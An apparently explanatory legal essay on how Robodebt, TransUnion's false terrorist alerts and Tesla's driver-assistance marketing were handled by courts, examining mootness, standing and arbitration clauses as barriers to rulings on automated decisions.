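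| 1 | $0 | $600 | $700 | $300 | $300 |
| 2 | $200 | $550 | $700 | $300 | $250 |
| 3 | $2,600 | $0 | $700 | $300 | −$300 |
| 4 | $0 | $600 | $700 | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $2,800 | $1,750 | $2,800 | $1,200 | $550 |

Averaging makes Leo appear to owe $550, although he received exactly what he was entitled to. His benefit cannot fall below zero, so he loses at most $600 for his busy fortnight. Spreading those wages over the quiet fortnights cuts his benefit in each of them as well. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages. Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

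When the figures did not match, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the department usually assumed the average was right. It also added a 10 percent "recovery fee", which would bring Leo's debt to $605. Before Robodebt, staff had looked into the most suspicious mismatches themselves, sometimes by contacting the employer. Only 7 percent of mismatches had led to a debt (Carney 2018, *Robo-Debt Illegality*).

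In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, made these findings, which Beach (2026) quotes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

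### Decisions the public could not read

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first level held private hearings that the department did not normally attend, and its decisions were not published. The second level heard both sides and usually published its decisions.

The department mostly lost at the tribunal's first level. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 decisions questioned the use of averaging and about 114 accepted it. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) takes these figures from the Royal Commission's report. Kyrou, a federal judge, headed the tribunal at the time of writing. About 29 of the decisions questioning averaging came before the end of May 2017, two and a half years before Robodebt ended.

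Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided one of these cases in March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent no one, and its written arguments skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt.

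That decision cleared one person's debt. Other tribunal members did not have to follow it, and most people facing a similar debt had no way of finding it. The department did not mention it in later cases. The Royal Commission found that it should have, because Australian government agencies have a duty to litigate fairly. The department carried on averaging, noting that tribunal members did not all agree.

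Keeping the tribunal's decisions private mainly protected the department. The decisions describe welfare recipients' income and personal circumstances, which is a decent reason for privacy, but a tribunal can remove names.

### Why the department did not appeal

An appeal to the second level would have produced a published decision, and from there the question could have gone to the Federal Court. The department never appealed, because its lawyers reviewed the adverse decisions and concluded that they contained no legal error. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the department's continued use of the method those decisions rejected.

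A less flattering explanation appears in a May 2018 recommendation against challenging a decision, which included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. But The New Daily (2023) reported an email in which a public servant said that failing to appeal a decision wiping out a debt would "open up Pandora's box". The Royal Commission also found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse decisions.

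An agency need not appeal every small loss. If the agency had appealed Carney's decision, the person who had just won would have faced a second hearing, this time against government lawyers. But it could have taken one case forward and paid that person's costs, or accepted the decisions and stopped. Murphy thought either course would have avoided much of the hardship.

People who won had nothing to appeal. People who lost could appeal, but many would not have known that others had won on the same argument. An article on Austaxpolicy, a tax and welfare policy blog, identified only one Robodebt case that had been decided at the second level, *Gosse* (2018). The government had already accepted that it needed actual fortnightly figures before the applicant brought that case, so the case did not test averaging.

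Carney complained in a 2018 article, published while the scheme was still running, that Australia's justice system had failed to expose the scheme's lack of legal foundation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and a parliamentary inquiry both examined Robodebt in 2017, but according to Austaxpolicy neither properly addressed whether the debts were lawful.

### Masterton: when the debt disappears

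Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne, went to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid to challenge the department's claim that she owed about $4,000. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt as zero and argued that the case should not continue.

The argument relies on mootness, the American term for the principle that a court will not decide a dispute once its ruling could make no practical difference to the parties. A plaintiff who had standing when she sued because of a real injury can still have her case dismissed as moot. In American federal courts, both rules have the same constitutional source. Australian lawyers more often speak of "utility". A declaration, which formally states the parties' legal rights, is a discretionary remedy, so a judge may refuse to make one that would have no practical effect.

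The mootness rule saves courts from answering hypothetical questions and from ruling in cases where neither side has much reason to argue well. But it also lets a defendant end an awkward case by giving the plaintiff what she wants. American judges therefore usually require a defendant that has stopped the disputed conduct to show that it will not start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off its No Fly List and argued that this made his lawsuit moot, and the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

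That exception might not have helped Masterton much. The government could have promised never to average her income again while continuing to average everyone else's. By wiping out the debt of each person who sued, it could have kept every individual case from reaching a ruling.

On June 11, 2019, the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, received a brief on the *Masterton* case that discussed the consequences of a ruling that the debt was unlawful, according to the Royal Commission text reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices.

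### Amato: a ruling by agreement

Victoria Legal Aid had a second client ready, Deanna Amato. She learned about her debt in January 2019, when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. The government said she owed $2,754 from her time as a student in 2012, and it had sent the letters to an old address (Carney, 2019). After she sued, the department recalculated her debt too, and Victoria Legal Aid (2019) reported the new figure as $1.48.

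This time the government did not press the argument that the case had become pointless, and the court planned a hearing for December, but the government conceded before then. On November 27, 2019, the court declared by consent that the demand on Amato was not valid, because the department's information could not establish that she owed the money. Carney noted that the concession came three years after legal experts explained what was wrong with the scheme.

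Both sides agree to a consent order, so the court does not test the losing side's arguments, and the order is a weaker guide for later cases than a contested judgment. The *Amato* orders still mattered a great deal. In May 2020, Robert announced that the government would refund everything it had collected on averaged debts. The government might have conceded less readily without the class action that the law firm Gordon Legal had filed eight days before the orders.

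### A class action settled twice

The class action, led by Katherine Prygodicz, claimed that the government had been unjustly enriched and negligent. In its defence, the government accepted that averaging did not prove a debt but denied that it had to return the money. It argued that some people had been overpaid, even though it had used an invalid method to work out how much.

The two sides settled on November 16, 2020, the first day of the trial. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. Because it had already refunded most of the money, the payment was in effect interest for the time the government had held it. This came to about $284 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified, before legal costs were deducted.

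Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called Robodebt "a shameful chapter". He thought the negligence claims were weak, and he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

A new Labor government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 and gave it more than 958,000 documents (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). The Commission published many documents that the class action plaintiffs had never received. These supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew or recklessly disregarded both that an act was unlawful and that it would probably cause harm.

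In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to file a late appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government settled again in 2025, before the appeal was heard, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement on June 23, 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder's $35 million is deducted, compensation would average about $3,500 each.

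Most of them can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for people from whom the government collected too much, and $1,000 for most others who can show some loss. An individual assessment can lead to much more, including up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some close relatives of people who died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death and the relative developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a government page updated in October 2026, says individual payments should start in mid-2028.

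Beach wrote that the misfeasance case was strongest for 2017 to 2019, when the problems were already apparent. Because the government settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

### What officials faced

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Wilson's conduct may help explain why the Ombudsman's inquiry did so little to stop the scheme.

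The commission cleared Morrison and the other three. It found too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences against Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired (The Point (2026)). Separately, a public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times (SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

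### Who chooses the case that gets a ruling

A welfare recipient usually has one case, while the department has thousands and can choose which to fight. The UnitedHealth patients allege a similar pattern, in which the insurer pays claims that reach the late stages of a Medicare appeal. Because Grant Bauserman also sought damages, his case survived after Michigan dropped its fraud findings. Carlissa Caudill's Tennessee case was a class action, so it continued after she regained her coverage.

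The evidence is much better in the Australian case because the Royal Commission had the internal advice about keeping averaging out of public view, whereas the UnitedHealth patients have so far only made an allegation. American government agencies and insurers can also face official investigations, but few investigations have nearly as much access to internal records as the Royal Commission had.

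Australian law also has no equivalent of the American standing rule, although people who sue there generally need some particular interest in the dispute. Whether a ruling would have any practical use mostly affects a judge's discretion, so the government's decision not to press that point in *Amato* helped the case go forward over a debt of $1.48. An American federal judge would have had to consider mootness even if both sides wanted a ruling. The Australian class action included people who had never gone to the tribunal, so its members did not face the exhaustion problem that the Medicare patients did.

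The tribunal has since been replaced by the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level welfare decisions that involve important legal questions, and the law creating the new tribunal requires this when its president considers a decision significant. The new tribunal can order a department to attend a hearing. Its president can send an important question to a senior panel, whose decisions most other members must consider in similar cases.

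Kyrou thinks these powers would have brought Robodebt before such a panel by about March 2017. But he concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by settling the chosen case on terms that suited the applicant. The president could then only have alerted ministers and referred the problem to an advisory council that reports to Parliament. Carney (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the law now handles individual welfare grievances well but that reform has not adequately addressed harms that affect many people at once.

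## TransUnion's false terrorist alerts: harm without standing

TransUnion, one of the three largest credit bureaus in the United States, defended its software through a full trial and lost, whereas the Australian government avoided a ruling on averaging by wiping out the debts of people who sued. In 2017 a federal jury in California awarded about $60 million to 8,185 people whose credit files TransUnion had marked as possible matches for terrorists and drug traffickers. Four years later, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them had no standing because they had not suffered the real injury that federal courts require. The jury had already found that TransUnion broke the law, so this threshold rule removed claims that had won at trial.

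### Two names and no birth date

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people with whom Americans may not do business, and a lender who deals with one of them risks a heavy fine. In 2002 TransUnion began selling lenders an addition to its credit reports that warned them when an applicant's name matched one on the list. Another company, Accuity, did the matching. It compared only first and last names and accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" would match "Cortes". According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), TransUnion collected no other information in its reports by name alone. Before it added a bankruptcy or a tax lien to a report, it also checked another detail, such as an address or a birth date.

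The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. TransUnion had decided that the Act did not cover the alerts because Accuity stored the list. Sandra Cortez sued in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected TransUnion's storage argument and suggested that the company could have compared birth dates. TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match" and began requiring both names to match exactly, which lowered the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

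If the rate means that the software wrongly flagged one person in 200, a lender with 100,000 applicants would get about 500 false alerts and probably no correct ones, since very few people on the list apply for American car loans. TransUnion could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

### Sergio Ramirez tries to buy a car

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list". The report named two men on the Treasury's list who supposedly matched him, but the birth dates it gave showed that one was 25 years older than Ramirez and the other at least six years older. The salesman refused to look into it further. Ramirez's wife eventually bought the car in her own name.

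When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. The company mailed him a copy of the report without the alert, and a day later it sent a letter telling him, "as a courtesy", that his name was a potential match. The letter did not explain how to dispute the match. Ramirez cancelled a family vacation abroad and consulted a lawyer, and TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company.

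Between January and July 2011, TransUnion sent the same kind of letter to 8,184 other people who had asked for their credit reports. Ramirez sued on behalf of all of them in February 2012.

### What became of $60 million

The class claimed that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep the alerts accurate, had left the alerts out of the files it sent to consumers, and had not enclosed a summary of their rights with the letter about the list. The jury agreed with all three claims and found the violations willful. For willful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person in place of proven losses, plus punitive damages. The jury awarded each class member $984.22 plus $6,353.08 in punitive damages.

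The Ninth Circuit thought the punitive damages excessive and cut them to four times the statutory damages. It upheld the rest of the verdict, reasoning that everyone in the class had faced a serious risk of harm.

TransUnion's records divided the class in two. During the seven months that the lawsuit covered, it had sent the reports of 1,853 people to potential lenders, and it had sent out none for the other 6,332. The Supreme Court's ruling followed that division for the accuracy claim, according to Howe, in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*. For the two claims about the mailings, it left only Ramirez:

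| Claim | Ramirez | The 1,852 others whose reports went to lenders | The 6,332 whose reports did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless matching | Standing | Standing | No standing |
| Alert left out of the file sent to the consumer | Standing | No standing | No standing |
| No summary of rights | Standing | No standing | No standing |

The two sides then settled for $9 million. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), the Northern District of California approved the settlement and put each class member's share at more than $2,200 after deducting lawyers' fees, costs and a separate payment to Ramirez.

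| Stage | People | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, 2017 | 8,185 | $7,337.30 | $60.1 million |
| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | 8,185 | $4,921.10 | $40.3 million |
| Settlement, 2022 | 1,939 | Over $2,200 | $9 million, including fees and costs |

This was a good result for the people who stayed in the case. The judge compared it with other settlements under the Act, which averaged $34.59 per person according to one survey.

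The settlement also invited the 6,332 to show that a third party had received their alert during the seven months. Only 305 filed a claim, and the settlement administrator accepted 147, a little over 2 percent of the 6,332. The accepted claims suggest that TransUnion's records, which both sides had relied on at trial, missed some people.

### Why an unsent alert did not count

The majority built on *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), another case about false information. Spokeo ran a website that published profiles of people, and Thomas Robins said that his had the wrong age, marital status, education and wealth, which hurt his chances of finding work. The Ninth Circuit had held that violating a person's rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act was usually enough of an injury to sue. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the injury must also be "concrete", meaning that it actually exists, and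 gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that would hardly hurt anyone.

An injury can be concrete without costing money. Under *Spokeo*, judges ask whether it closely resembles a harm that English or American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue over, and they give some weight to Congress's view. The justices sent Robins's case back to the Ninth Circuit without deciding whether he met this test. The Ninth Circuit found that he did, but left open what would happen if a company prepared a false report and never published it.

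Writing for five justices in *TransUnion*, Brett Kavanaugh compared the alerts to defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A person has no claim for defamation until somebody else receives the statement. Sending an alert to a lender was close enough to defamation that the 1,853 people whose alerts were sent did not have to prove that anyone had refused them a loan. Kavanaugh likened the alerts about the other 6,332, which stayed in TransUnion's files, to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021)).

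Ramirez's lawyers also argued that the 6,332 had faced a risk, since TransUnion could have sold their reports to a lender at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that standing depends on the remedy a plaintiff wants. A serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, as Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Hardens Concrete Injury* (2021) explains, but damages require a harm that has happened. The seven months had ended long before the trial, so the risk had passed.

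The division was somewhat arbitrary. Two people with identical false alerts could be treated differently because one applied for a loan in June 2011 and the other in August.

The 6,332 had another possible injury, because TransUnion had mailed them a letter linking their names to a terrorist list. The majority rejected this because there was no evidence that anyone but Ramirez had even opened the mailings. Their lawyers could perhaps have gathered such evidence, but they would have had to ask each person whether they opened the letter and how it affected them, and so many individual questions might have kept them from suing as a class.

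### Can Congress create an injury?

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. He argued that courts have long distinguished duties owed to the public from duties owed to a particular person, who can sue over a breach without proving further harm. For example, a landowner could traditionally sue a trespasser who had damaged nothing. Congress had required credit bureaus to take care over each consumer's file, so in his view each of the 8,185 could sue. He also thought the majority was wrong about the facts. He wrote that one needs only "common sense" to see that a letter calling someone a potential drug trafficker or terrorist is harmful (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021).

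Kavanaugh replied that this would "outsource Article III to Congress", a phrase quoted by National Review. Congress could turn any regulation into an individual right, and people could then sue over violations that had never affected them. He also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the job of enforcing the law for the general public, and that its officials choose which violations to pursue. Thomas answered that the majority had taken away Congress's power to define rights.

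In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan accepted *Spokeo* and its requirement of a concrete injury, but she would still have let all 8,185 class members sue. She thought the requirement would rarely defeat a claim that Congress had authorized. Her position seems the most convincing on these facts. Credit reports exist to be sold, so a false terrorist alert in one is much more dangerous than an insulting letter left in a drawer, and Congress had specifically tried to prevent that danger. The majority's concern about plaintiffs who lost nothing is more persuasive when the violation is minor, such as a wrong zip code.

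### The state courts as an alternative

Article III limits only the federal courts, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets people sue in state court. Thomas therefore suggested in a footnote that the ruling might be a "pyrrhic victory" for TransUnion, because it would leave only state courts to hear these class actions (Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*).

A defendant that moves a case from state to federal court, which is called removal, must show that the federal court has jurisdiction, including that the plaintiff has standing. If the judge finds no concrete injury, federal law requires the judge to send the case back instead of dismissing it. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking garage operator removed a lawsuit over receipts that showed too much credit card information, then argued that the plaintiffs had no concrete injury. It won a dismissal,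 but the Seventh Circuit ordered the case returned to state court.

Companies have therefore asked state judges to require a concrete injury too. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, devoted a chapter of its paper on *TransUnion* to defending against such suits in state courts. The effort succeeded in Illinois, in a case against Walgreens. Calley Fausett had added money to a prepaid debit card at one of its stores, and her receipts showed ten of the card's 16 digits, although federal law allows no more than five. A trial judge certified a class of about 1.6 million people. At the statutory minimum of $100 each for a willful violation, Walgreens would have owed about $160 million.

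The Illinois Supreme Court ended the case in *Fausett v. Walgreen Co* (2025). The justices said Illinois does not follow federal standing law, but they applied an Illinois rule with much the same result. When an Illinois statute gives "any person aggrieved" the right to sue, as the state's biometric privacy law does, a person can sue over the violation alone. The justices found no such wording in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so Fausett had to show a concrete injury. She had kept the receipt at home in a sealed plastic bag in a filing cabinet, and the court held that a higher risk of identity theft was too speculative to support damages. The court's reading of the Act is rather weak, since the Act makes a violator "liable to that consumer", which fairly clearly identifies who can recover damages.

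California's appeals courts disagree about whether claims under the Act require a concrete injury. One court required it in *Limon* (2022). Another refused to follow *Limon* on June 4, 2026, in *Askins v. CRST Expedited*, a job applicant's suit over background-check forms (Fliegel and Simons, *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement* (2026)). The *Askins* court reasoned that plaintiffs need not have any losses because Congress had offered fixed damages as an alternative to proven losses. A third appeals court held in February 2026 that people can sue under California's own background-check law without showing actual harm (AALRR, *California Court Allows Case to Move Forward* (2026)).

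This disagreement could matter in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which job applicants accuse a hiring-software company of compiling data about them and rating them for employers without the disclosures that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. They filed in California state court, and the case is now in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In July 2026 Eightfold was asking the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it is a software company and not a consumer reporting agency (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). If the judge instead found that the applicants had no concrete injury, the case would return to state court, and its survival could depend on whether the judge there followed *Limon* or *Askins*.

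### Classes that include unharmed people

Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs standing to collect damages in federal court, but the Supreme Court did not decide when members must show it. The Ninth Circuit had said that only the representative needs standing when a judge certifies the class, and that the judge can remove unharmed members before awarding money.

The Supreme Court agreed to take up the question in *Laboratory Corp. v. Davis*, in which blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, over check-in kiosks they could not use. Labcorp objected that the class included blind people who had never wanted to use a kiosk. On June 5, 2025, the justices dismissed the case in one sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning that they should not have taken it (Howe (2025), in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards*). They gave no reason, though Consumer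 Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Avoids Class Action Review Due to Mootness Concerns* (2025) points to doubts about whether the dispute was still live.

Kavanaugh alone dissented from the dismissal, and he would have held that federal courts may not certify a damages class that includes unharmed members. The dismissal left the federal appeals courts divided on the question, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition on Uninjured Class Members as Improvidently Granted* (2025).

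The timing can greatly change the size of a case. About 77 percent of Ramirez's class turned out to have no standing, so under Kavanaugh's rule the judge could not have certified it. Ramirez's lawyers would have had to limit the class to people whose reports went to lenders, and TransUnion would have gone to trial facing about 1,850 claims instead of 8,185. Defendants say that counting unharmed people inflates the possible damages and pressures companies to settle weak cases. Plaintiffs answer that they often can't tell who was harmed until the company hands over its records, which may happen only after they sue.

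### A wrong score that nobody has used

Nora Blake's neighbor, who has a stranger's wages in his file but is still receiving his payments, is in much the same position as the 6,332 class members. Under *TransUnion* he cannot get damages in federal court for the entry alone. If the agency stops payments every June to anyone whose recorded wages are too high, he may be able to get a court order in May to prevent the cutoff, because the harm is close and likely. But he has to learn of the error and act before the payments stop, and the agency has no reason to tell him about it.

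If the agency shares his file with another office, the comparison with defamation is less helpful, because overstating someone's wages does not plainly damage his reputation the way calling him a terrorist does. A label such as "probable fraud" would be closer to TransUnion's alert, while a low score on a scale that only the company understands would be harder to classify. If someone refuses him a job or a loan because of the score, he no longer needs the comparison, since he has lost something tangible.

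Before *TransUnion*, a federal appeals court had considered unused entries in a 2018 case about a government database of truck drivers' safety records. It accepted that a false entry could be an injury in itself, depending on how the government meant to use it. But it held that some drivers lacked standing because the government had virtually eliminated the risk that anyone would see their entries.

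In July 2026 a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to an AI tool in *Thele v. Google*. Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs said that Gemini could have read their medical and financial messages, but they did not identify any data that it had read or used. The judge found no concrete injury (Wen, 2026) and refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off, which consumers cannot do with an entry in a credit bureau's files. Three Cigna members likewise lost most of their legal claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their insurance claims.

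The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see their files, which is meant to help them find such errors early. TransUnion left the alerts out of those files, and after the Supreme Court's ruling only Ramirez could sue over the omission. The Act's time limits make this worse, because a person must sue within two years of discovering a violation or five years of its occurrence, whichever is earlier. If a credit bureau sends a woman an incomplete file in 2026, and the missing entry first leads a lender to deny her a mortgage in 2032, she has no standing to sue over the file in 2026, and her time to sue runs out in 2031.

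## Tesla's driver-assistance systems: arbitration for buyers, a jury for bystanders

A jury heard the claims over TransUnion's false alerts, although most of the class then lost on standing. Most people who order a Tesla agree to take disputes with the company to arbitration instead of a jury. That agreement generally binds only the people who made it, so a bystander hit by a Tesla can still sue in court. This is why two lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance software came out very differently, one brought by buyers who say the company misled them and the other by victims of a fatal crash.

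Tesla's software steers a car and does not judge people as nH Predict or MiDAS did. But comparing the buyers' case with the bystanders' case is useful because both involved the same company, and both sets of plaintiffs relied on statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla's basic system is Autopilot. For several thousand dollars more, buyers could add Full Self-Driving, which recognizes traffic lights and steers on city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it.

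### One click and thirty days

A customer who orders a Tesla online finishes by clicking a "Place Order" button. A line above the button says that by ordering she accepts the order agreement, which is linked in blue. That agreement contains an arbitration clause, which Gilliam (2023) quotes in *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*. Under the clause, a single arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organization that runs arbitrations, decides disputes about "any aspect of the relationship", including what Tesla said about its products before the sale. The buyer cannot join a class action, but she can go to small claims court. Tesla pays the AAA's fees, and the hearing takes place in her home city or county.

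A buyer who wants to opt out of arbitration must send Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing. Few people are thinking about a lawsuit then, and some do not have the car yet. Marc Dobin, a lawyer who later took Tesla to arbitration, bought his Model Y in June 2021 and received it in September, according to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Ordered to Refund Lawyer $10,600 for Undelivered Self-Driving Feature*. If his contract had the usual deadline, it passed before he had the car.

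An arbitration clause can bind a buyer who never read it if the website gave her reasonable notice of the terms and her click showed that she accepted them. Judge Haywood Gilliam of the Northern District of California thought Tesla's page easily met this standard, since the sentence about the terms was as large as the text on the button and the blue link was some of the only color on the screen. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had refused to enforce terms in gray type "barely legible to the naked eye". It also ruled against the skincare company Musely in October 2025 because its website gave too little notice (Bloomberg Law, *Musely Loses Bid to Arbitrate Consumer's Website-Wiretap Suit*, 2025). Tesla had trouble in Kansas in 2019, when buyers said they had ordered by phone and the company could produce only an undated, unsigned agreement.

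Most other carmakers sell through dealers, which makes an arbitration clause harder for them to use. The Ninth Circuit held that one manufacturer could not rely on a clause in a buyer's contract with a dealership, and in May 2026 it declined to reconsider (Mealey's' *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Car-Maker's Appeal Of Denial Of Arbitration* (2026)). But manufacturers can put a clause in their own documents, and in a tentative ruling the Santa Barbara Superior Court enforced one printed in a car's owner's handbook and warranty booklet.

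### How class bans became enforceable

Two Supreme Court rulings, each decided five to four, are the main reason companies can ban class actions in these contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued on behalf of themselves and other customers after AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. At the time, California courts refused to enforce class-action bans in take-it-or-leave-it consumer contracts if customers accused a company of cheating many people out of small sums.

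The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration clause on grounds that would undo any contract. The Concepcions argued that California's rule was such a ground because it applied to bans on class lawsuits as well as class arbitrations. Justice Antonin Scalia held for the majority that the Act preempted the rule. He reasoned that class arbitration is slower and more formal than individual arbitration and exposes a company to an enormous loss with almost no right to appeal. AT&T's clause was unusually generous, promising at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company's last offer. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any sensible lawyer would take a $30.22 case.

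*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) extended the result to employment. Epic, a health software company, had emailed its staff an arbitration agreement that they accepted by continuing to work. Jacob Lewis wanted to sue for overtime together with colleagues, relying on a federal labor law that protects workers who act together. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that this law protects organizing and collective bargaining and does not address class actions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg predicted in dissent that employers would get away with underpaying people whose individual losses were small.

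A court can still refuse to enforce an arbitration clause that is unconscionable under state contract law. In California, that means the clause is unfair both in its terms and in how the company obtained agreement to it.

### Four buyers in arbitration and one too late

Five buyers sued Tesla in September 2022, alleging that for years it had falsely suggested its cars were about to drive themselves. Tesla's records showed that four of them had accepted its arbitration clause and that the fifth, Thomas LoSavio, had opted out.

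The four argued that the clause was unconscionable because it was "buried in small font" and because Tesla had not sent them the AAA's rules. Gilliam disagreed, noting that the clause had its own text box in an agreement only a few pages long. He also counted the right to opt out in Tesla's favor. That reasoning is standard, but it gives a company credit for offering an opt-out that it has little reason to expect many customers to use.

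Under the California case *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), a contract cannot take away a person's right to seek an order protecting the public from a deceptive practice. The buyers also argued that, because of this rule, such requests belonged in court. Gilliam answered that *McGill* only forbids contracts that block these requests both in court and in arbitration, and he saw nothing in Tesla's clause to stop an arbitrator from hearing them. He paused the four buyers' claims and asked for a progress report every 120 days.

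LoSavio's problem was instead the time limit on his claims. He paid $8,000 for the self-driving features in January 2017 and sued more than five years later, although the longest limit was four years. He argued that the time had not started to run because Tesla kept renewing its promise. Gilliam found that courts had accepted this theory in advertising cases only for people who kept buying the product. He added that LoSavio could presumably see the system's limits each time he drove.

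I find that last point unconvincing. A car that cannot yet drive itself is what you would expect if the company had promised that it soon would. But LoSavio had not said that he saw or relied on Tesla's later statements, which made his argument hard to accept as written. Gilliam let him try again.

On September 30, 2023, the judge also refused to order Tesla to stop using the name "Full Self-Driving" while the case continued, because no plaintiff then had a live claim before him. He did not consider whether the name was misleading.

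### A class of people without the clause

LoSavio rewrote his complaint, now saying that he had discovered the deception in April 2022, and in May 2024 the court let his fraud and negligence claims go forward. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin, who had taken over the case, certified a class action in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

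She defined two groups entitled to seek damages. Both consisted of people who had paid separately for Full Self-Driving and who either got the car in California or lived there:

- people who bought or subscribed between May 19, 2017 and July 31, 2024 and had opted out of arbitration;
- people who did so between October 20, 2016 and May 19, 2017, before Tesla's clause applied.

If two neighbors read the same web page and paid the same price for the same package, only the one who mailed a letter within 30 days would belong to the class. LoSavio's purchase falls in the earlier period. The public version of the order redacts the size of each group, but Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) puts the total in the thousands.

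The surviving claim concerns a statement on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024 that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the older computers of people who had bought the self-driving package. Lin left out Musk's separate prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, because the evidence included only four instances of it and didn't show that most buyers had seen it.

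The damages class depended on whether nearly every buyer had seen the hardware statement, because otherwise each buyer's exposure to it would be a separate question. Tesla produced data showing that more than 11 million people visited its site in December 2019 and only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin gave these figures little weight because most visitors were not buying Full Self-Driving. Since Tesla runs no television advertising and sells directly to customers, she inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read the page describing it.

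Tesla appealed before trial, and the case was paused in January 2026 while the Ninth Circuit considered the appeal (Mealey's, *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). On October 16, 2026, a three-judge panel threw out the class certification, finding too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, Claims Journal reports. Lin's inference seems a fair guess about careful shoppers, but nothing in her order suggests that anyone had asked a sample of buyers what they read. The drivers have since asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

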